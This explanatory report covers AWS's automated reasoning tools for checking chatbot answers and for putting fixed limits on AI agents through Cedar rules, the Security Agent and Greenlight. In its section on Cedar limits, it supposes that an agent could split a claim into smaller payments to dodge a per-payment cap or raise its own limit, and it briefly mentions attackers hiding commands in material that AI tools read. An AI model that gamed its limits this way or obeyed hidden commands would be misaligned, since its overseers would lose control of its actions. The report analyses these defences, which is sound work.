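An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval can do harm in a regulated business, while an unconfirmed answer can go to a human or back to the language model for revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers marked VALID from 9% to 46%. Those marks came from the checks themselves, so the increase doesn't prove that the answers became correct. Three translations also require three calls to a language model, which take 5 to 15 seconds on average.

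The solver's advantage is clearest when a policy requires several steps of arithmetic. In one example, a senior citizen has $35.40 for a park ticket that normally costs her $35.75, and a chatbot says she can't afford it. Two Claude models agreed. The solver found that she could get in by buying discounted credits, even though using them reduced her senior discount. This worked only because the translation had captured the credit rules correctly.

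The paper also notes that the faulty answers used in the test may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice. The test doesn't establish a 99% rate for any particular customer, whose documents and questions will differ.

### Wrong translations with the right verdict

A test can pass even when the translation is wrong. Suppose an employee says she works full days, three days a week, and has 10 months' service. The chatbot tells her she qualifies for leave. All three models misread "full days" and set *full-time* to true. The verdict is still INVALID, which is correct, because 10 months is too short. A tester who looks only at the verdict will miss the mistake. A colleague with the same hours and 18 months' service then asks the same question, the models make the same mistake, and the system approves a false answer.

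Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this kind in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, another paper with AWS authors. They collected 950 translations of 197 problems and used a solver to compare each with a reference translation. Of these, 260 differed in meaning from the reference but led to the same verdict. The verdict alone can't distinguish these from correct translations, so the researchers compared other ways to do so.

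They scored each method by how often it would rank a correct translation above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863. A language model they trained to recognize faulty translations scored 0.961, and 0.955 after they removed test problems whose text also appeared in its training data. However, this checker is itself a language model and gives a probability rather than a proof.

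Another common approach is to translate the logic back into English and compare it with the original. It scored only 0.578 on a smaller set of examples. One reason, according to *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026), is that the return translation can preserve the original mistake. If a model has turned "more than 12 months" into *months* ≥ 12, another model may loosely render that as "over a year", and the two sentences will seem to match.

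Clark and Katz check the model's translation with a grammar and a solver rather than another language model. Their system derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-built grammar of English, and the solver tests whether the translation is equivalent to one of them. The system allows for more than one meaning because a sentence like "every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same book. It abstains when the grammar cannot cover a sentence or the search is incomplete.

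When they used it to filter translations in standard reasoning tests, every answer that got through was correct. This still depends on the grammar producing only legitimate readings, and those tests are simpler than a staff handbook. The system's logic also has no built-in arithmetic, so it could not check the 12-month limit in the leave rule as AWS encodes it.

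## Fixed limits for AI agents

Automated Reasoning checks examine a chatbot's answers. By December 2025, Rungta was talking mostly about AI agents, programs built on language models that can use tools to take actions such as paying an insurance claim or changing a company's code. A company can hold back a chatbot's answer until someone has checked it, but an agent may send a payment before anyone checks it. Coding assistants also produce software faster than security teams can review it.

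She addressed both problems that month at AWS's re:Invent conference, in session INV214 and at a press roundtable. MENA TECH published the roundtable as a Q&A. Geronimo published a feature that very probably draws on the same roundtable, because both articles include many of the same points in nearly the same words. The wording differs slightly, so at least one outlet edited her, and the quotations are more reliable for her meaning than for her exact words.

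### Zero trust and Cedar

Rungta told the roundtable that roughly 80% of security spending goes to reacting to incidents. She wants to reverse the ratio so that most of it goes to building secure systems. Neither article gives a source for the figure.

Rungta was asked whether automated reasoning had "really moved the needle on zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside the company's own network. She pointed to Cedar, AWS's open-source language for writing authorization rules that a computer can analyse. Her conference profile, *Neha Rungta*, lists her as an author of the 2024 research paper on Cedar. She said that Cedar is one common way to write such rules for many kinds of system, including agents, and that AWS had "answered part of the question" by defining what good authorization looks like; the rest depends on whether people use it.

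Rungta's answer describes what AWS has built, and it supports only the claim that a company can now write exact rules for its agents. She gave no figures on how many companies use Cedar or whether those companies have fewer break-ins.

### An insurance limit in Cedar

In Geronimo's article, Rungta gave the example of an agent that processes insurance claims. She said a person shouldn't have to review every decision, so a company might let the agent handle claims below a certain amount, which she didn't specify, and send larger ones for review.

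As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It names who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to, and it can add conditions. The company would need two rules:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"claims", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.amount <= 1000 };

permit (principal in Team::"reviewers", action == Action::"pay", resource);
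```

The first rule lets the agent pay claims of up to $1,000, and the second lets human reviewers pay claims of any size. Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits, so it blocks the agent from paying $1,001, however good the agent's reasons are. Cedar doesn't forward the refused claim, so the company's own software has to pass it to a reviewer.

After a few months without trouble, the company might raise the limit to $2,000 by changing one number. A solver can compare the two versions, as with the leave rule, and confirm that the edit affects only claims above $1,000 and up to $2,000.

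Rungta calls such limits "soft boundaries" because a company can tighten or loosen them as it learns. The name is slightly misleading, since each limit is absolute until someone changes it. MENA TECH's version of her phrase, "soft but deterministic boundaries", is clearer.

She also warned that hard boundaries "stifle innovation". Her warning is reasonable for a payment limit, which is a guess that the company can improve with experience, but other rules should not change. For example, a company that must not pay claims under investigation can add a rule that forbids those payments, and in Cedar a forbid rule overrides any permit.

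### What an exact limit leaves open

The $1,000 rule limits the size of a payment but doesn't check whether the payment is correct. If the agent accepts a forged invoice for $600, the rule allows the payment. The rule caps the loss from one mistake at $1,000, but a thousand such mistakes could cost $1 million.

The rule also applies to each payment separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which studies how to turn an agent's written instructions into Cedar rules, describes the language as "stateless by design", meaning that it keeps no record of earlier requests. An agent could therefore split a $4,500 claim into five payments of $900 and stay within the limit each time. To prevent this, the company's software would have to keep a running total for each claim and supply it to Cedar, and someone would have to write a rule limiting that total. The paper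 describes plans to let rules refer to an agent's earlier actions.

If the agent misreads $9,000 as $900 on a scanned form, Cedar will apply the rule correctly to the wrong amount. Cedar's validator can catch some mistakes in the rules themselves. According to *AutoCedar*, it checks every rule against a schema, a list of the things and properties that rules may mention. It would therefore reject a misspelled "ammount" but accept a limit of 10,000 that should have been 1,000, because both are valid numbers.

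### Keeping the rules away from the agent

If a company puts the limit in the agent's instructions, it may not hold, because a language model can misread instructions and an outsider can try to override them. In INV214, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, warned about attackers who hide commands in material that a developer's AI tools will read. A separate program that checks each payment doesn't read that material.

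At the same conference, AWS announced such a program, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which is part of its platform for running agents and checks their actions as they happen. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* reported it as one of three additions, along with tools for evaluating agents and a memory of past episodes. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* describes it as blocking unauthorized actions through "deterministic controls that operate outside of the agent code". Rungta mentioned it only in passing, as the next place where Cedar would run.

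For a soft boundary, this separation matters as much as the rule itself. An agent that can edit the figure 1,000 can raise its own limit, so the company must also restrict who can change the rules.

Herzog said that AWS first built general-purpose helpers and thought of them as something like human colleagues, but that groups of specialized agents worked better. Specialized agents are also easier to restrict, because an agent that does only one job needs few permissions, while one that handles everything for a team needs access to nearly everything the team has.

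### The comparison with web certificates

Rungta conceded that AWS can't make anyone work this way. "Someone could still build a system with non-deterministic authorisation," Geronimo quotes her as saying. "Nothing physically stops that." She expects pressure from users to persuade developers instead. If people and companies refuse to connect to systems that lack such rules, developers will have a reason to add them. She cited as a precedent web certificates, which she said were controversial twenty years ago and which people now take for granted.

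The precedent supports Rungta's point that a security measure can go from contested to routine, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen with AI agents. A certificate shows that a website controls the address it claims, and a browser can check that in a moment. Visitors rarely have to decide anything, because browsers warn them when a certificate is missing or invalid. An outsider can't tell from the connection whether a company's agent obeys exact rules, because that depends on the company's internal systems. Someone would have to inspect those systems and vouch for them, and something like a browser would have to block the ones that fail. Rungta did not say who would do either job.

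A valid certificate doesn't show that a site is honest, since a fraudster can get one too. An insurer could likewise perfectly enforce rules that let its agent pay a million dollars without review.

### Regulation, investment and ease of use

MENA TECH also reports that Rungta called designing products for countries with different regulations one of the hardest challenges and said that much compliance work is still manual. Even AWS relies on outside experts in some jurisdictions, because it can't train every engineer in every country's rules. She imagined an agent that could help someone build a financial app for Greece by finding the relevant regulations, turning them into technical requirements and monitoring the app as it changes. She pointed to aviation, where certification had to change when autopilots arrived and changed differently in the United States and Europe.

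The difficult part of her proposal is turning law into requirements. When AWS's system translated an airline's refund policy into logic, it left out the exceptions, and financial regulation is longer and less tidy. Rungta expects that people will still help define and validate such controls.

When asked whether current spending on AI is justified, Rungta compared the moment to the early internet and to pets.com, an online pet shop that failed in 2000. She said some companies will disappear but the technology will stay. She sees chatbots and code generation as a "training ground" for larger gains in fields such as chemistry and manufacturing. Her view of the technology's future doesn't settle whether investors are paying too much. She also said that today's infrastructure isn't fully ready and that electricity is already a constraint.

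Rungta insisted that good security shouldn't require a trade-off with ease of use. In Geronimo's article, she gives the example of Block Public Access, which AWS made a single switch and eventually the default because, she said, 99.9% of storage buckets don't need to be public. This approach works because nearly everyone wants the same setting, but no single limit suits every insurer. A lower limit leaves more claims waiting for a reviewer, and a higher one allows larger mistakes, so each insurer has to make the trade-off for itself.

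Her other remark on the subject, that "confusion is actually worse than friction when it comes to security," holds up better. Her example was access analysis, which lets an owner notice that a contractor who left six months ago still has access.

### Road lines and concrete barriers

Rungta spoke in INV214 on 3 December, the day after AWS announced its Security Agent, and used her part of the session to explain the agent. Kazuya published an automatically generated transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, with a warning about errors. The transcript garbles the name of the Shai-Hulud computer worm, for instance, so paraphrasing Rungta from it is safer than quoting her.

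Rungta began with a distinction Amazon uses internally between intentions and mechanisms. Intentions are things people want to happen and try to do, so somebody has to remember them and keep checking. Mechanisms are intentions that a company has built into its systems so that they work without anyone remembering. She compared intentions to the lines painted on a freeway and mechanisms to the concrete barriers.

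Block Public Access is a mechanism for bucket owners, but the team behind each AWS service has to connect the service to it, as the S3, DynamoDB and EFS teams have done. For new services, customers' protection therefore depended on the team's intention to make that connection. A team might not know that it should, because only critical services that let customers share resources between accounts need the connection, Rungta said, and the guidance was scattered across many internal sources.

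AWS's remedy was to give the Security Agent a list of security requirements and have it compare design documents with them. Rungta showed a review of a fictional service, which took the agent less than a minute:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | 11 |
| Met | 5 |
| Not enough information | 2 |
| Not met | 1 |

The one the service failed was Block Public Access. The team would learn this before writing any code, when it is cheap to fix.

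Her other example was Daffodil (if the transcript has the name right), an internal AWS library that connects a service to the IAM permission system. AWS has proved it correct, but Rungta pointed out that the proof doesn't help a team that has never heard of the library. A design review wouldn't catch that the library was missing, because connecting to IAM is so routine that teams rarely write it down. So the agent also reviews code. In her example, it found a new service whose developers had left Daffodil out and gave them instructions for adding it.

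### A judgement, not a proof

Daffodil and the Security Agent offer very different kinds of assurance, although the barrier image applies to both. Daffodil is a library backed by a proof. When the Security Agent reports that a service meets five requirements, it is giving a judgement based on a document in ordinary language. That judgement may be wrong and may differ on another run. Cedar always returns the same decision for the same rules and request.

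It would also be hard to notice when the agent wrongly marks a requirement "not applicable". The team would object to a false report of failure, but it would have little reason to recheck a result that gives it less work. More than half of the results in Rungta's example were "not applicable", and deciding which requirements apply was the problem she wanted the agent to solve.

The agent is still a mechanism by her definition because it runs on every review without anyone having to remember it. But a concrete barrier stops the car even if the driver isn't paying attention, while the agent is closer to a rumble strip, which alerts a drifting driver but lets them carry on.

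Rungta described it in much the same way at the roundtable. The agent comments on proposed code and lists findings on design documents, and "it's up to the end user to implement them," she said. The reason she gave is that people turn off a tool that interrupts them too often. In her view, closer integration might follow as trust grows, but people would still be involved, spending their time deciding what they want from security while the agent searches for outdated libraries.

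AWS (2025) used stronger wording than Rungta in its announcement, saying that the agent "automatically validates" requirements and delivers "consistent security policy enforcement across all teams". Rungta's description is more accurate, because a recommendation that a team may ignore isn't enforcement. AWS first offered the agent as a preview. It later announced on the AWS Security Blog that the agent's penetration testing, in which it attacks a customer's application to look for weaknesses, was generally available.

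Rungta did not say, in the session or at the roundtable, how often the agent misses a problem or raises a false alarm. Herzog gave such figures for other agents, which screen Amazon's transactions against sanctions lists. Measured against past decisions, those agents found every match they should have, and 96% of the matches they reported were correct. Similar figures for design reviews would help a company decide how much to trust those reviews.

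Companies can use proof instead of judgement to check some requirements. Byron Cook of AWS said in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that AWS can apply its existing proof tools to changes that agents make. He described an analysis across Amazon that traces where data flows, for example to ensure that no service writes passwords or keys to its logs. Such an analysis needs a precise property and the actual code. A design document contains neither, so an AI reviewer may be the best option at that stage.

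### AWS Greenlight

No known talk or interview by Rungta dates from 2026. AWS's *Where security focus goes deeper every day*, the security programme for re:Invent 2026, lists Chet Kapoor, Herzog and Eric Brandwine as its main speakers. It advertises more than 120 sessions, so she may have spoken at a smaller one.

At that conference AWS introduced Greenlight, which combines much of what she had discussed. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. An agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the company decides what to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's documents and records of its agents' actions. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before approving a change, people can see which scenarios and past actions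 it would block, much as reviewers of Automated Reasoning checks judge generated scenarios. AgentCore or a separate sandbox then enforces the approved rules where the agent can't alter them.

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, made the case for it with a calculation, which Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports. An agent that errs in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The sum is roughly right:

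0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

It assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Greenlight can stop only the errors that break a rule. An agent that pays the forged $600 invoice stays within its limits at every step, and if Greenlight blocks an agent's forbidden action, the agent still hasn't finished its work. The rules make failures less dangerous but don't bring the success rate close to 100%.

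Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". As with Automated Reasoning checks, that can be true only once the rules are in logical form. With Greenlight, a language model drafts the rules and infers some that nobody wrote down. Rungta's 2024 question of how anyone knows that the rules are right therefore still applies, and people have to check them.

Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, was more measured in an interview reported in Knight's *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (2026). He said that even proving whether data is accessible, which sounds simple, is very hard in a large system. He also said that people still make the hardest decisions in Amazon's security operations, such as whether to approve a potentially intrusive countermeasure.
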